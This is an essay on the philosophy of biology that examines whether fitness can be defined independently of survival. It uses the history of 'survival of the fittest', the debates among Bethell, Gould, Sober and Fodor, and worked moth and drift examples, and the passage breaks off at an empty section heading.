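# Can fitness be defined independently of survival? The circularity objection to selection-based explanations

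## The circularity charge and what it takes to answer it

Natural selection makes some heritable traits more common in a population and others rarer because those traits affect survival and reproduction. It requires that individuals vary, that some of this variation is inherited, and that variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. In *Fitness*, Ramsey and Pence cite the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 version of this list, in which the last item is "fitness differences".

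A selection-based explanation explains why a type is common by its advantage over rivals in surviving, reproducing or being kept. Biologists explain the colours of moths this way, economists have explained the habits of surviving firms this way, and some forecasters reason similarly about which AI systems will dominate. All of them assume that the successful type is fitter. The circularity objection is that "fitter" has no meaning here apart from success. If the fittest are those that survive, then "survival of the fittest" means only that survivors survive.

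The phrase "survival of the fittest" does not appear in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Darwin wrote there that individuals with any advantage over others would have "the best chance of surviving", and he called the preservation of favourable variations natural selection. The philosopher Herbert Spencer first used the phrase to restate Darwin's idea in an October 1864 instalment of his *Principles of Biology*. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached natural selection independently, urged Darwin to adopt it in a letter of 2 July 1866. Critics kept taking the word "selection" to imply an intelligent chooser, and Wallace thought Spencer's phrase would stop them. He called it "the plain expression of the facts", which nobody could deny or misunderstand, and described natural selection itself as "so necessary & self evident a principle". Later critics objected to the phrase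 because it seemed impossible to deny, which was part of the reason Wallace had recommended it.

Darwin replied warmly on 5 July but objected that the phrase could not serve as a noun governing a verb. He also still saw some advantage in a term that linked nature's selection with the breeder's. Whether "natural selection" would be rejected, he joked, must now depend "on the survival of the fittest". In the fifth edition of the *Origin* (1869), he added Spencer's phrase to the title of the fourth chapter and in thirteen places in the text, and he called it "more accurate" than his own. He also changed "preservation of profitable variations" in one sentence to "survival of the best-fitted individuals". A profitable variation is a trait that one can look for, but "best-fitted" doesn't specify what makes the individuals fit, which leaves room for the circularity objection. Darwin did, however,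 also keep the older wording about advantages and chances.

### The charge in steps

The objection runs as follows.

1. Biologists explain why some types leave more offspring than others by calling them fitter.
2. Biologists define the fittest as those that leave the most offspring.
3. Put the definition in place of the word, and the explanation becomes: those that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring.
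4. That sentence holds whatever happens in nature, so it explains nothing that happens there.

The novelist Samuel Butler made an early version of the charge in 1879 by calling natural selection a truism. *Evolution and Philosophy*, from the TalkOrigins Archive, a website that answers creationist arguments, notes that Wallace was already defending natural selection against the charge in 1873.

Some biologists have accepted the second step themselves. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane conceded in 1935 that the phrase "survival of the fittest" was "something of a tautology", but saw no harm in it, since most mathematical theorems are tautologies too. The embryologist C. H. Waddington wrote in 1960 that natural selection "turns out on closer inspection to be a tautology", and in the same passage praised its power as a weapon of explanation. The philosopher Brady (1982), in *Dogma and Doubt*, quotes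 both men with some amazement. In 1968 Waddington again defined the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation" (gametes are eggs and sperm). His views are weak evidence of a consensus, though, because Polikoff, in *C. H. Waddington and modern evolutionary theory*, counts him among the most persistent critics of the mathematical population genetics of his day.

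Biologists had a practical reason to define fitness by reproduction, since offspring can be counted. The alternative, ecological fitness, is how well an organism's traits meet the demands of its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* explains that these demands are probably too many to count, and that no common scale exists for adding up how well an organism meets them. Defining fitness by reproduction, however, gave the critics their second premise.

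The charge reached a wide public in the 1970s. Norman Macbeth, a lawyer, set it out in *Darwin Retried* (1971). The philosopher Karl Popper took up the argument in 1974 and called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme", a verdict he later withdrew. The journalist Tom Bethell followed with "Darwin's Mistake" in *Harper's* in February 1976, an article that *Tautology 3* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009) says drew on Macbeth. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould replied the same year in *Darwin's Untimely Burial*, which gives a fair summary of Bethell's reasoning.

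Bethell's argument rests on a contrast between animal breeding and nature. Darwin opened the *Origin* with breeders, who know what they want before they breed. A pigeon fancier can point to the best bird in the loft while all the birds are still alive, so "the best birds were kept" really does explain why the next generation looks as it does. Nature has no such goal. Bethell concluded that Darwin had borrowed the breeder's independent criterion without being entitled to it, and that later biologists, once they noticed, fell back on defining fitness as survival. The contrast also applies more generally, between breeder settings, where people set the criterion of success and decide what to copy, and ecosystem settings, where nobody sets it and success is whatever spreads in an open environment. Bethell's complaint has force in ecosystem settings.

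Gould replied that some traits are better designs for a given environment "by an engineer's criterion", whether or not they go on to spread. A shaggy coat is such a trait when the climate cools. But he conceded that Bethell's criticism applies to much of the technical literature, especially abstract models that track the numbers of hypothetical genes.

An answer to the charge can dispute the argument at more than one point. Gould rejects the second step and offers another definition of fitness. Haldane accepts the original definition but denies that the resulting truism is a problem.

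### Three complaints

In *Doubts about Darwin*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Bethell (1979) made three separate complaints within a few lines: that the theory is a tautology, that it may not explain the variety of life, and that no possible observation could falsify it.

A sentence that is true by definition is true because of what its words mean, and that is often not a fault. Brady's example is "husbands are married men", which is useful to someone who does not know the word "husband". The problem arises when a speaker offers a definition as a cause. A doctor who says "Your deafness is caused by an impairment of your hearing" sounds as if he is giving a diagnosis, but he has only told the patient that he is deaf because he is deaf.

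A sentence can also be untestable without being true by definition. Brady asks for two sets of observations, one for the supposed cause and one for the effect, each identifiable without the other. "If the right conditions obtain, the harvest will be good" does not meet this requirement. The right conditions might be rain in May and a dry August, which are distinct from a good harvest, but the speaker has not specified them. Brady thinks most of the critics who alleged tautology were really worried about untestability. In his view, Darwin's own formulation, with an environment acting on traits, was never tautologous, but it was an open question whether anyone could identify the advantageous traits in practice. He quotes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who wrote in 1975 that no biologist could reliably judge which characters of a species are useful, neutral or harmful.

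The remaining complaint is that the theory explains nothing. A torn eardrum explains deafness because it is a fact beyond the deafness itself. In *Natural Selection and the Criteria by Which a Theory Is Judged*, Brady similarly requires biologists to identify a trait, distinct from leaving more offspring, that makes its bearers likely to leave more.

If a sentence is true by definition, it can't be tested or serve as a causal explanation. But a sentence that can't be tested, or that explains nothing, need not be true by definition. "The types that spread last year will spread this year" can be tested and could easily be false, yet it doesn't explain why any type spreads. Conversely, cold may really be the reason that mammoths grew thick coats even if, as Brady objects, the evidence about whether the cold or the coats came first is inconclusive. A reply to one complaint may therefore leave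 another unanswered. All three complaints can also be true of the bare slogan without applying to a particular claim about particular animals.

### Two hundred moths

Suppose 100 pale moths and 100 dark moths live in the same wood, and 20 pale and 60 dark ones are still alive at the end of the season. (These numbers are invented; the real experiments are covered with the evidence from biology.) Someone explains that the dark moths survived better because they were fitter.

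If fitness means the fraction that survived, the dark moths have a fitness of 0.6 and the pale ones 0.2. These numbers are just the survival counts written as fractions, so using fitness to explain the result amounts to saying that more dark moths survived because more dark moths survived.

The same emptiness can hide inside a formula. Population geneticists compute how the make-up of a population changes with a simple recursion:

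*new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness*

The dark moths start with a share of one half. Mean fitness across the whole population is 0.4, because 80 of 200 moths survived. The new share of dark moths is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 0.75, and a walk through the wood confirms it: 60 of the 80 survivors are dark. This looks like a successful prediction, but it could not have failed. Write each term as a count:

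- old share = dark moths before / all moths before
- fitness = dark survivors / dark moths before
- mean fitness = all survivors / all moths before

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the "before" numbers and leaves dark survivors divided by all survivors, which is the definition of the new share. If we calculate fitness from this season's survivors, the recursion is an identity, so it holds no matter which individuals survive.

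The TalkOrigins Archive defends such equations by pointing out that Newton's *F = ma* also has an equals sign. The comparison is only partly right, because a physicist can measure force with a spring balance and mass and acceleration by other means, and the three results might not fit the equation. The moth equation is like Newton's only if someone obtains the fitness values by a second method.

Camouflage offers one. Suppose that before the season a biologist notes that the tree trunks are dark with soot, pins dead moths of both colours to the bark, and records how often birds take each colour. From these attack rates and the number of birds in the wood, she calculates that 55 per cent of living dark moths should survive, and 25 per cent of pale ones. The recursion now gives the dark moths a new share of 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.4, about 69 per cent. The actual figure is 75 per cent. She expected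 55 dark and 25 pale survivors, and chance could easily produce the observed 60 and 20, so her estimate stands. Had 30 dark and 50 pale moths survived, that would have been strong evidence against it. "The dark ones survived because they were fitter" now means that birds overlooked them against dark bark, which could have been false and which adds information that isn't in the survival count.

### Where the number comes from

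The arithmetic was the same in both cases, but the fitness values came from different sources. The many definitions of fitness in the literature are easier to compare when sorted by the source of the value. The labels below are not standard.

A *same-outcome measure* is a fitness value calculated from the same survival or reproduction it is meant to explain. The values 0.6 and 0.2 are same-outcome measures. They are a good record of what happened, and a biologist may need them to describe how strong selection was, but they cannot explain that outcome.

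An *earlier-outcome measure* is a value estimated from past survival or growth and used to predict later survival or growth. If half the dark moths and a quarter of the pale ones survived last summer, the recursion predicts a dark share of two thirds after this one. That prediction can fail, so it is not true by definition. But the measure doesn't explain why the survival rates differ, so it can't be used to predict when the difference will stop. If the air clears over the winter and pale lichen covers the trunks, a prediction based on last summer's figures will still favour the dark moths.

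A *trait-based measure* is a value calculated from traits and environment without counting survivors or descendants. The estimate from pinned moths is one. It can be wrong, it gives a reason for survival, and it changes when the bark changes. Gould's engineering criterion would be another if someone spelled it out, but he does not explain in his essay how an engineer would score a coat of hair.

Whether a fitness measure is independent of the outcome matters more than when it was taken. A biologist could pin her moths in October, after the deaths, and still have a trait-based measure, as long as the season's count didn't affect the result. It is more common, and harder to spot, for a measure that appears to be based on traits to depend on the outcome. Bethell imagined a wolf born with stronger legs than the rest of its pack. It outruns the others to food a few times, then drops dead because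 its legs overstrain its heart. An observer will credit the legs if the wolf thrives and blame them if it dies. Either explanation is about traits, but the observer chose it after seeing the result, so the fitness judgement is a same-outcome measure. A fair test is whether someone who had not seen the count could have reached the same value.

Bethell drew a stronger conclusion, that fitness must always be identified with survival because only the whole animal lives or dies. This does not follow from the wolf example, which shows that the value of a single trait depends on the rest of the body. That dependence makes trait-based measures of fitness difficult and sometimes wrong, but because they can be wrong, they are at least not empty.

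### Survival, reproduction and luck

The moth example has so far counted only survival. Ramsey and Pence divide fitness into at least two components: viability, which is survival to maturity, and fecundity, which is the production of offspring after that. Suppose each surviving dark moth leaves 3 offspring and each surviving pale moth leaves 9. Both colours then leave 180 offspring, so each has a fitness of 1.8 per original moth (0.6 × 3 and 0.2 × 9). The dark moths survived better but were no fitter. If fitness means total reproduction, then "survival of the fittest", taken literally, is sometimes false. The circularity charge can still be made, because the critic can replace "survive" with "leave the most offspring" throughout. The same is true over longer periods, where the unit to count is a lineage, meaning an ancestor with all its descendants.

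The distinction between realised and expected fitness is more important. Realised fitness is the actual number of survivors or offspring. Expected fitness is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A moth with an even chance of leaving no offspring or four has an expected fitness of 2, although it will never leave exactly 2. Both kinds of fitness can apply to one organism or to a whole type, such as dark moths. The fitness of a type is called its trait fitness.

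Realised fitness makes no allowance for luck. Brady quotes the philosopher of biology David Hull on the temptation to judge fitness in hindsight. On that view, every organism that dies childless has zero fitness, so one identical twin may count as extremely fit and the other as hardly fit at all. Biologists need to allow for luck because they recognise drift, a change in the frequencies of types due to chance rather than differences in fitness. Ramsey and Pence point out that anyone who equates fitness with the outcome cannot draw this distinction.

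If colour made no difference and every moth had a 40 per cent chance of surviving, a large wood with 100 moths of each colour would almost never produce a result as lopsided as 60 dark survivors to 20 pale. In a small wood with 5 of each, the same proportions mean 3 dark survivors and 1 pale, and a gap at least that wide in favour of the dark moths would turn up about one time in six. The dark moths' realised fitness is three times that of the pale moths in both woods. But in the small wood their expected fitness may be no higher, because the gap could be due to luck, and more evidence could settle the question.

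Expected fitness also gives content to a more careful version of the slogan, which philosophers call the principle of natural selection: if *x* is fitter than *y* in an environment, *x* will probably leave more descendants there. If fitness meant realised fitness over the same period, the fitter type would leave more descendants by definition, and "probably" would add nothing. But a type with higher expected fitness can still leave fewer descendants, so fitness is distinct from the outcome. One influential account therefore treats fitness as a propensity, a probabilistic disposition grounded in an organism's physical properties and circumstances, much as fragility is grounded in the structure of glass.

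The distinction does not settle how to estimate expected fitness. If a biologist counts the survivors, concludes that the dark moths' chance of survival must have been about 0.6, and then cites that chance to explain why 60 of them survived, her explanation is still circular. She avoids the circularity if she instead estimates the chance from how well the moths blend into the bark and how birds hunt them.

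## The view that the principle is a truism and does no harm

A serious defence of the principle starts from Haldane's comparison of "survival of the fittest" to a mathematical theorem. Surveyors use Pythagoras' theorem all the time, even though no triangle could refute it, but they still have to measure two of the sides. On this view, the principle of natural selection can be true by definition or by proof, and the measurements supply the facts about nature. The philosopher Elliott Sober titled one section of *The Nature of Selection* "A Little A Priori Truth Never Hurt Anyone", where an a priori truth is one that someone can know without relying on observation.

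### A proof that still informs

The geneticist R. A. Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. In its simplest form it applies to types that breed true and keep the same fitness from one generation to the next. The mean fitness of such a population rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Fisher's own version, which covers sexual organisms, uses only the part of the variance that comes from the additive effects of genes.)

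If 100 individuals of type A leave 1 offspring each and 100 of type B leave 2 each, mean fitness is 1.5. Each type differs from the mean by 0.5, so the variance is 0.25. By the theorem, the mean should rise by 0.25 / 1.5, or 0.167, to 1.667. A direct count gives the same result, since the next generation has 100 A and 200 B, and (100 × 1 + 200 × 2) / 300 is 1.667.

The proof takes one line. If *w* is the fitness of a type and *m* the mean, the recursion from the moth example multiplies each type's share by *w / m*. Averaging fitness over the new shares gives the average of *w*² divided by *m*, and so

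*new mean − old mean = (average of w² − m²) / m = variance / m*

Most people could not have guessed this result, and they might get its consequences wrong. A population split equally between fitnesses of 1.4 and 1.6 also has a mean of 1.5, but its variance is only 0.01, so its mean rises by less than 0.007. In the population of A and B, the rise slows as B takes over, and the second generation adds 0.133, bringing the mean to 1.8. Once every individual is B, the variance is zero and selection can no longer raise the mean.

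The proof also shows a biologist what to check. If every offspring were equally likely to be A or B whatever its parent, the mean would stay at 1.5, so she needs to know that the types breed true. If B did well only while it was rare, its fitness would fall as it spread, and the forecast would fail. She also needs to know what produced the variance, because the arithmetic is the same whether B left more offspring through better camouflage or through luck. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* likewise argues that the terms of a more general identity, from which Fisher's theorem follows, have a causal meaning only if one adds substantive assumptions about what causes what.

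### Sober's causal truths

Sober goes further than Haldane and claims that some a priori truths are about causes, although David Hume held that only experience can teach us about causes. In *A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection*, Sober (2011) separates three kinds of statement. "This caused that" and "this promoted that" are about events that happened, and only evidence can support them. "This would promote that" does not imply that either event occurred, and Sober thinks such statements can be mathematical truths. The standard models of natural selection consist of these "would promote" statements, while biologists doing empirical work on selection defend claims about what actually caused or promoted what.

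His simplest example concerns zebras. If lions catch slow zebras more often than fast ones, and nothing else makes zebras differ in fitness, then fast zebras are fitter. We can know that this conditional statement is true without observing any animals, but we have to observe them to learn whether lions do catch slow zebras more often and whether fast zebras have fast foals.

Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females is less obvious. Every animal has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have exactly as many young as the females. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 160 young. The average male has 8 and the average female 2. A parent with ten sons can then expect 80 grandchildren, and a parent with ten daughters only 20. Any heritable tendency to produce sons will spread until sons are no longer scarce. If mating is random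 and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, the sex ratio settles at one to one. If brothers mate with their sisters instead, the same reasoning predicts a surplus of daughters.

A model like this might show only how an even sex ratio could arise, or it might describe a regularity found in nature, two roles that the philosopher Anya Plutynski distinguishes for laws and models in biology. To find out whether the possible explanation is the actual one, biologists have to study mating and parental investment in the field, which they can do without first knowing the sex ratio.

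Sober thinks that selection models are a priori, unlike those of Newtonian mechanics, whose premises have to include an empirical law. Díez and Lorenzano (2015), in *Are natural selection explanatory models a priori?*, disagree. They argue that the zebra model also needs empirical premises, namely that zebras escape lions by running and that escaping predators helps an animal leave descendants. Once these are included, the conclusion follows logically, just as Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's second law and the weight of the body. They therefore find no sense in which the biological models are a priori and the mechanical ones are not.

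If they are right, Sober's contrast fails, but the case for harmlessness gets stronger, since few people think that *F = ma* discredits physics. The comparison is limited, though, because biologists have no law that gives an organism's fitness from its traits in the way that Newton's law of gravitation gives the force on an apple or a moon from masses and distances. Dark wings, for example, may help a moth on sooty bark and harm it on lichen.

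### Dropping the principle, or using it as a guide

The philosopher Kenneth Waters argued in 1986 that Darwin's theory never needed the principle. He agreed with critics that the principle is either tautological or untestable, and he thought that redefining fitness as a propensity would not rescue it. But he thought the critics were wrong to suppose that the theory contains nothing else. Darwinians claim that some organisms are fitter than others and infer that the fitter ones will probably reproduce more. Waters saw no reason to turn this inference into a special law. People similarly infer that a fragile glass will probably break if it falls, without needing a law of physics that fragile things tend to break. This argument removes the need for the principle, but a critic can still ask how anyone knew the glass was fragile before it broke.

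A related proposal keeps the principle but treats it as a family of definitions. On this approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls semantic, each way of specifying fitness defines a different kind of evolving system. The claim that a certain population of finches satisfies one of these definitions can be false, even though the definition itself cannot. Opponents question what this approach gains, since each specified version could equally be called an empirical generalisation about the populations it fits.

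The philosopher Robert Brandon regards the theory as a prescription for research rather than a body of general laws. His own formula for expected fitness contains a term that a biologist can fill in only after studying the case. Díez and Lorenzano similarly describe the general principle as a guide for research, in which biologists look for a heritable trait and for something it helps its bearer do that leads to more descendants. The trait might help a moth hide from birds, for example, or a peacock attract mates. Biologists can test these specific versions, and if the birds in some wood turn out not to hunt by sight, biologists drop the camouflage hypothesis and try another. No such failure refutes the general principle. Being impossible to refute would be a serious fault in a hypothesis, but people judge a research guide by what it leads them to find.

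Popper moved toward this view. According to the Encyclopedia, he first dismissed natural selection as unfalsifiable and later accepted it as a respectable organising principle for biology, though still an untestable one. In a lecture published in 1978, he retracted his claim that it was untestable. He now said that biologists could formulate the theory so that it was testable, and that in this form it did not hold in every case. A truism has no exceptions, so his 1978 position gives less support than his previous one to the view that the principle is a harmless truism.

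### Can a truism state a cause?

Lange and Rosenberg (2011), in *Can There be A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection?*, deny that Sober's examples can be both certain in advance and causal. They compare the principle of natural selection to Molière's joke about the doctor who says opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Anyone can know without an experiment that swallowing something with this power would promote sleep. But opium's chemical structure causes the sleep, and the doctor has not mentioned it. Lange and Rosenberg think that fitness, like the dormitive virtue, is merely the property of having some other property that is the cause. They worry that counting the second-level property as a cause too could force us to accept third-level and fourth-level causes.

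Lange and Rosenberg add that an a priori statement can explain something without explaining it causally. For example, a mother cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. The numbers explain why she fails by making success mathematically impossible, which Lange and Rosenberg distinguish from causing the failure.

Elgin and Sober (2015), in *Causal, A Priori True, and Explanatory*, accept that the principle leaves out why one trait is fitter than another, but reply that every causal statement leaves something out. They also doubt that dispositions cause nothing, and note that Lange himself had abandoned that claim by 2013. Lange and Rosenberg had already granted that the numbers in the strawberry example would promote the mother's failure, so Elgin and Sober find it strange that Lange and Rosenberg refuse to call the explanation causal. The two cases also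 differ, because higher fitness only makes a trait likely to spread, whereas the mother was bound to fail.

Their most effective reply concerns sex ratios. Having five sons and five daughters is an ordinary fact about a parent, hardly a disposition, yet it affects how many grandchildren the parent will have. Lange and Rosenberg did not discuss this example. The example also shows why the dispute looks different from case to case. A field biologist can count sons and daughters before any grandchildren are born, but if she knows only that A is fitter than B, she has nothing to count. The dormitive-virtue comparison therefore remains a fair criticism of the principle taken by itself.

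Bradley (2016), in *A priori causal laws*, defends even the bare principle. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's account of mental states. A desire to stay dry explains why someone reaches for an umbrella, although the connection between the desire and the action is part of what "desire" means. A brain state causes the action. That state could have failed to cause it, but then it would not have counted as a desire to stay dry. In the same way, the trait that makes dark moths fitter could have failed to make them spread, but then it would not have made them fitter. Bradley also accepts causes at two levels, since a baseball and the molecules in it both break the window.

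He admits, however, that on the simplest definition of fitness the explanation amounts to "the trait increased because an increase was likely". One of his remedies is a fuller definition, on which a fitter trait spreads because ecological interactions cause systematic differences in reproduction. This remedy is sensible, but the added content comes from ecology, and researchers have to find out what the interactions are.

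Campbell and Robert (2005), in *The structure of evolution by natural selection*, had already complained that philosophers stopped discussing the tautology problem without solving it. They list six reasons for thinking it solved and find all of them inadequate:

- The principle is only a rule of method.
- Scientific theories can contain tautologies.
- The principle now has a narrower scope than it once had.
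- Theories are models and not exceptionless laws.
- Philosophers widely accept that fitness is a propensity.
- Philosophers have given up operationalism, on which a term means the procedure for measuring it, and verificationism, on which a statement has meaning only if observation could verify it.

This list includes Haldane's defence and versions of Brandon's and the semantic approach. All six defences are good reasons to allow a truism somewhere in a science, but a biologist could accept them and still measure fitness by the outcome it is meant to explain. Campbell and Robert keep the principle but reinterpret it as a model of how evolution by natural selection works.

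### Fodor and the charge of storytelling

The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a more hostile conclusion, first in articles and lectures and then in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Harnad's *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (2009) sets out the argument before answering it. Traits come in bundles, so a fox may be both swift and smooth-tailed. We could ask a breeder of such foxes which trait he wanted, but nature has no preferences, so Fodor concluded that the theory doesn't entitle anyone to say that selection was *for* swiftness. In his view, biologists look at what happened and compose a plausible history. Bethell had used the same contrast between breeders and nature, but he was asking for a criterion of fitness, whereas Fodor wanted to know which trait selection had favoured.

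Harnad agrees that the principle is partly a tautology, that it is not a law like *F = ma*, and that it does not pick out any particular trait of any particular animal. He even takes "fitness" to mean the relative success of heritable variants, which is the definition that the circularity charge relies on. But he points out that before Darwin it was not obvious that organisms vary in heritable ways, or that differences in reproductive success had shaped the traits they now have. Those claims could have been false, and they led biologists to ask how inheritance works and what made some traits more successful than others. Biologists can test whether swiftness or a smooth tail helps a fox by altering one and leaving the other alone. Harnad also sees no deep difference between breeders and nature, because a breeder is part of an animal's environment and culls animals much as predators do.

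Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, traces the argument to the claim that selection cannot favour one of two perfectly correlated traits without favouring the other. This complaint is narrower than the charge of tautology, and Sober (2008) had already offered a counterexample. A toy lets only round marbles through, and in one batch all the round marbles, and no others, are red. Only red marbles reach the bottom, but they get there because they are round. Fodor granted this but replied that we can tell which trait matters because we know how the toy works, and that the theory of natural selection describes no such mechanism for nature as a whole.

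Fodor is right about the general theory, but biologists can look for the mechanism in each case. If every dark moth in a wood also had long antennae, they could paint some short-antennaed pale moths dark and see whether birds then overlooked them. They could write down their prediction before releasing the moths, so the result would be more than a history written afterwards. Fodor's description fits better where nobody can separate the traits any longer, as with the mammoth's coat.

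### The missing measurements

The worked example of Fisher's theorem began with fitness values of 1 and 2, but the theorem doesn't specify how a biologist should obtain them. If she gets them by counting this season's offspring, they are again same-outcome measures. *tautology 6 a resolution*, a later post in the Evolving Thoughts series, accepts that the principle is a tautology inside a model with real biological content, but adds that the model needs rules of interpretation connecting it to actual organisms.

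Counts from earlier seasons avoid that problem, but the Encyclopedia points out that an earlier difference in offspring numbers might have been due to drift, and checking it against still earlier counts raises the same doubt. To escape the regress, the biologist needs a way to detect the difference in fitness without a census. The pinned moths on sooty bark would give her that for one trait in one wood. Calling the principle a harmless truism does not help her work out how to do the same for other traits and environments, or whether she can.

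## Fitness as success in an environment, with persistence as its measure

Darwin usually worked out which animals were fitter from their traits and surroundings, as the biologist with the pinned moths did. In the *Origin* he imagined a season when food is short and deer are the wolves' most plentiful prey. The swiftest and slimmest wolves would have the best chance of surviving, and a reader can follow this reasoning without knowing how many wolves of each build survived. He also discussed the beetles of Madeira, where about 200 of the 550 known species could not fly. His main explanation was that the wind blows flying beetles out to sea, so those that flew least had the best chance of surviving. The proportion of wingless beetles was even higher on the nearby Desertas islands, which are more exposed.

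Philosophers have since turned this way of judging ecological fitness into a definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which follows Daniel Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), *x* is fitter than *y* if *x*'s traits solve the "design problems" of their environment more fully than *y*'s do. Since the definition doesn't mention offspring, the claim that the fitter wolves left more offspring could be false.

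### Gould's engineer

Gould's engineering criterion, the core of his reply to Bethell, is an informal version of the same idea. Gould also answered Bethell's contrast between breeders and nature by arguing that, for the pigeons, a breeder's wishes are a change of environment. If the owner of a loft likes fan-shaped tails, a fan-shaped tail is an advantage there before he has kept or culled any birds. Likewise, a colder climate makes a thick coat an advantage before any animal has survived because of it.

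Gould then asked whether anyone had ever seriously denied that the better designed survive, and many nineteenth-century biologists had. The palaeontologist Alpheus Hyatt thought that lineages age as individuals do, and that in a lineage's old age the best-designed animals die out and deformed ones take over. Supporters of the theory of orthogenesis held that some evolutionary trends cannot stop once begun, even when they ruin the animal. They thought Irish elks had died out because their antlers kept growing until the animals caught them in trees or sank under their weight into bogs. Others blamed the extinction of sabre-toothed cats on teeth so long that the cats could no longer open their jaws wide enough to use them.

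These theories were wrong, but they were not self-contradictory, so "the better designed survive" can't be a truism. But to test it, biologists have to judge the design without relying on whether the animal died out. An anatomist can do this for the cats by measuring how far the jaw opens. The elk is harder to judge, because someone who knows that it died out may be tempted to call its antlers a bad design for that reason.

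The engineer also needs to know the organism's environment. As Gould points out, Darwin used "improved design" to mean better suited to the immediate local environment, and he delighted in parasites that had become simpler as they adapted. A flightless beetle is well designed for a windy island but may be poorly designed for other places.

### Expecting 7:3 and getting 5:5

*Matthen and Ariew's obituary for fitness* (Rosenberg and Bouchard, 2005) contains the best argument that biologists need ecological fitness. It is a reply to the philosophers Matthen and Ariew, who wanted to remove the notion from the theory of natural selection.

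Suppose equal numbers of two types, *a* and *b*, live in the same valley. Earlier censuses put their fitnesses in the ratio 7:3, so out of every ten offspring, *a* should leave seven. In the next generation, each type leaves five. Rosenberg and Bouchard see three possible explanations:

- The estimate of 7:3 was right, and drift produced the even result.
- The estimate was wrong, and there was no drift.
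- The estimate was wrong, and there was drift as well.

The Encyclopedia adds the possibility that the principle of natural selection is false, but sets it aside.

Drift here still has causes. Rosenberg and Bouchard compare it to a run of four heads in a thousand tosses of a fair coin. Four tosses in a row come up heads 6.25 per cent of the time, but the run came at tosses 20 to 23 because of how the thumb flicked the coin on those tosses, which the percentage does not explain. Similarly, some rockfalls and late frosts in the valley may have happened to hit *a* harder than *b*. Someone who had followed every birth and death might see this, but a census records only the totals.

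Citing last year's census, which showed 7:3, only starts a regress of earlier counts, any of which could be due to drift. Rosenberg and Bouchard conclude that the biologist needs a way to identify the difference in fitness without relying on a census.

Knowing about the traits could give her that access. Suppose *a* has a thicker coat, and cold is the main cause of death in the valley. She can measure how quickly each type loses heat and look up how cold the winter was. Drift is the likely explanation if *a* does keep warmer, the winter was as cold as usual, and a rockfall buried several of *a*'s dens. If the winter was mild, 7:3 may have been right for earlier years but wrong for this one. If both coats insulate equally well, she has reason to doubt that the coats ever made a difference.

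The regress is less severe than Rosenberg and Bouchard suggest. If *a* really has a 7:3 advantage and the biologist counts only ten offspring, *a* will leave five or fewer of them about 15 per cent of the time. If she counts a thousand, it will almost never leave 500 or fewer by chance. Each further census near 7:3 would also make drift a less likely explanation of the whole series. She still can't be certain, but the same is true of a heat-loss measurement. The real weakness of past censuses is that they apply to this season only if it resembled the earlier ones in the ways that matter, and she can't learn from the head counts which ways those are.

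### Repeating the generation

She could also stop the regress with an experiment. She puts 50 of each type into each of twenty enclosures and counts the offspring. If the types were equally fit, drift would favour *a* in some enclosures and *b* in others, and the chance of *a* coming out ahead in all twenty would be less than one in a million. If *a* does come out ahead in all twenty, she can rule out drift without knowing anything about coats. Rosenberg and Bouchard's claim that ecological fitness is the only way to decide the question is therefore too strong.

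Ramsey and Pence point out that estimating an organism's chances of reproducing requires many similar organisms, perhaps even clones, in similar environments, which biologists can rarely arrange. In such experiments, assigning animals to enclosures at random helps control for unnoticed differences. But it can't make an enclosure resemble the valley, and if the fence keeps out foxes, the result may not apply where there are foxes.

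The twenty counts also measure only earlier outcomes. To learn why *a* does better, and whether it still would in a warmer climate, the biologist has to find out which trait matters, perhaps by trimming the coats of half the animals. Knowing about traits is most useful when conditions change or when nobody can repeat the history, as with mammoths.

### Adding up the problems

The demands of an environment may be too many to count and share no common scale, as the Encyclopedia objects. But a biologist comparing two types can ignore every demand that both meet equally well. If the dark and pale moths differ only in colour, she needs to study only what colour affects. If one type meets some demands better and none worse, it is fitter whatever scale is used.

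The lack of a scale matters when there is a trade-off, because the definition doesn't fix how much each trait counts. Suppose the thick-coated animals score 9 for warmth and 4 for speed, and the thin-coated ones score 5 and 7. If the two scores are added, the thick-coated animals win by 13 to 12, but if speed counts double, the thin-coated ones win by 19 to 17.

A biologist can estimate expected survival rates from separate causes of death. Suppose that tests with penned animals suggest that an ordinary winter kills 10 per cent of thick-coated animals and 30 per cent of thin-coated ones. Suppose also that observed chases suggest that wolves will catch 20 per cent of the remaining thick-coated animals and 10 per cent of the remaining thin-coated ones. The expected survival rates are then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, for thick coats and 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, for thin coats. Both effects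 are measured in terms of survival, but the figures come from tests and observations separate from the survival count that the biologist wants to explain. Multiplying them could still mislead her if, for example, cold animals run more slowly.

Without such a model, comparing designs doesn't let us predict how fast a type will spread. *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection* (Matthen and Ariew 2002) makes this complaint about "vernacular" fitness, an organism's selective advantage in the informal sense. Vernacular fitness is comparative, so it can't explain the size of an evolutionary change. *Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober 2001) likewise notes that biologists use fitness both to describe how an organism relates to its environment and as a number for predicting change. The design-problem definition covers only the description.

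Because of this gap, heat-loss measurements in the valley may show that *a* has an advantage, but not whether the ratio should be 7:3 or 6:4. Rosenberg and Bouchard propose propensities to leave offspring as a fallible measure of ecological fitness. De Cesare (2022), in *Values in evolutionary biology*, reports an analogy from Rosenberg and the biologist Daniel McShea, who note that seconds and years measure time without defining it. Offspring could measure fitness in the same way. But Rosenberg and McShea also ask how anyone could measure a propensity to leave descendants independently of the number of descendants, and the analogy does not answer that question.

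### Which environment?

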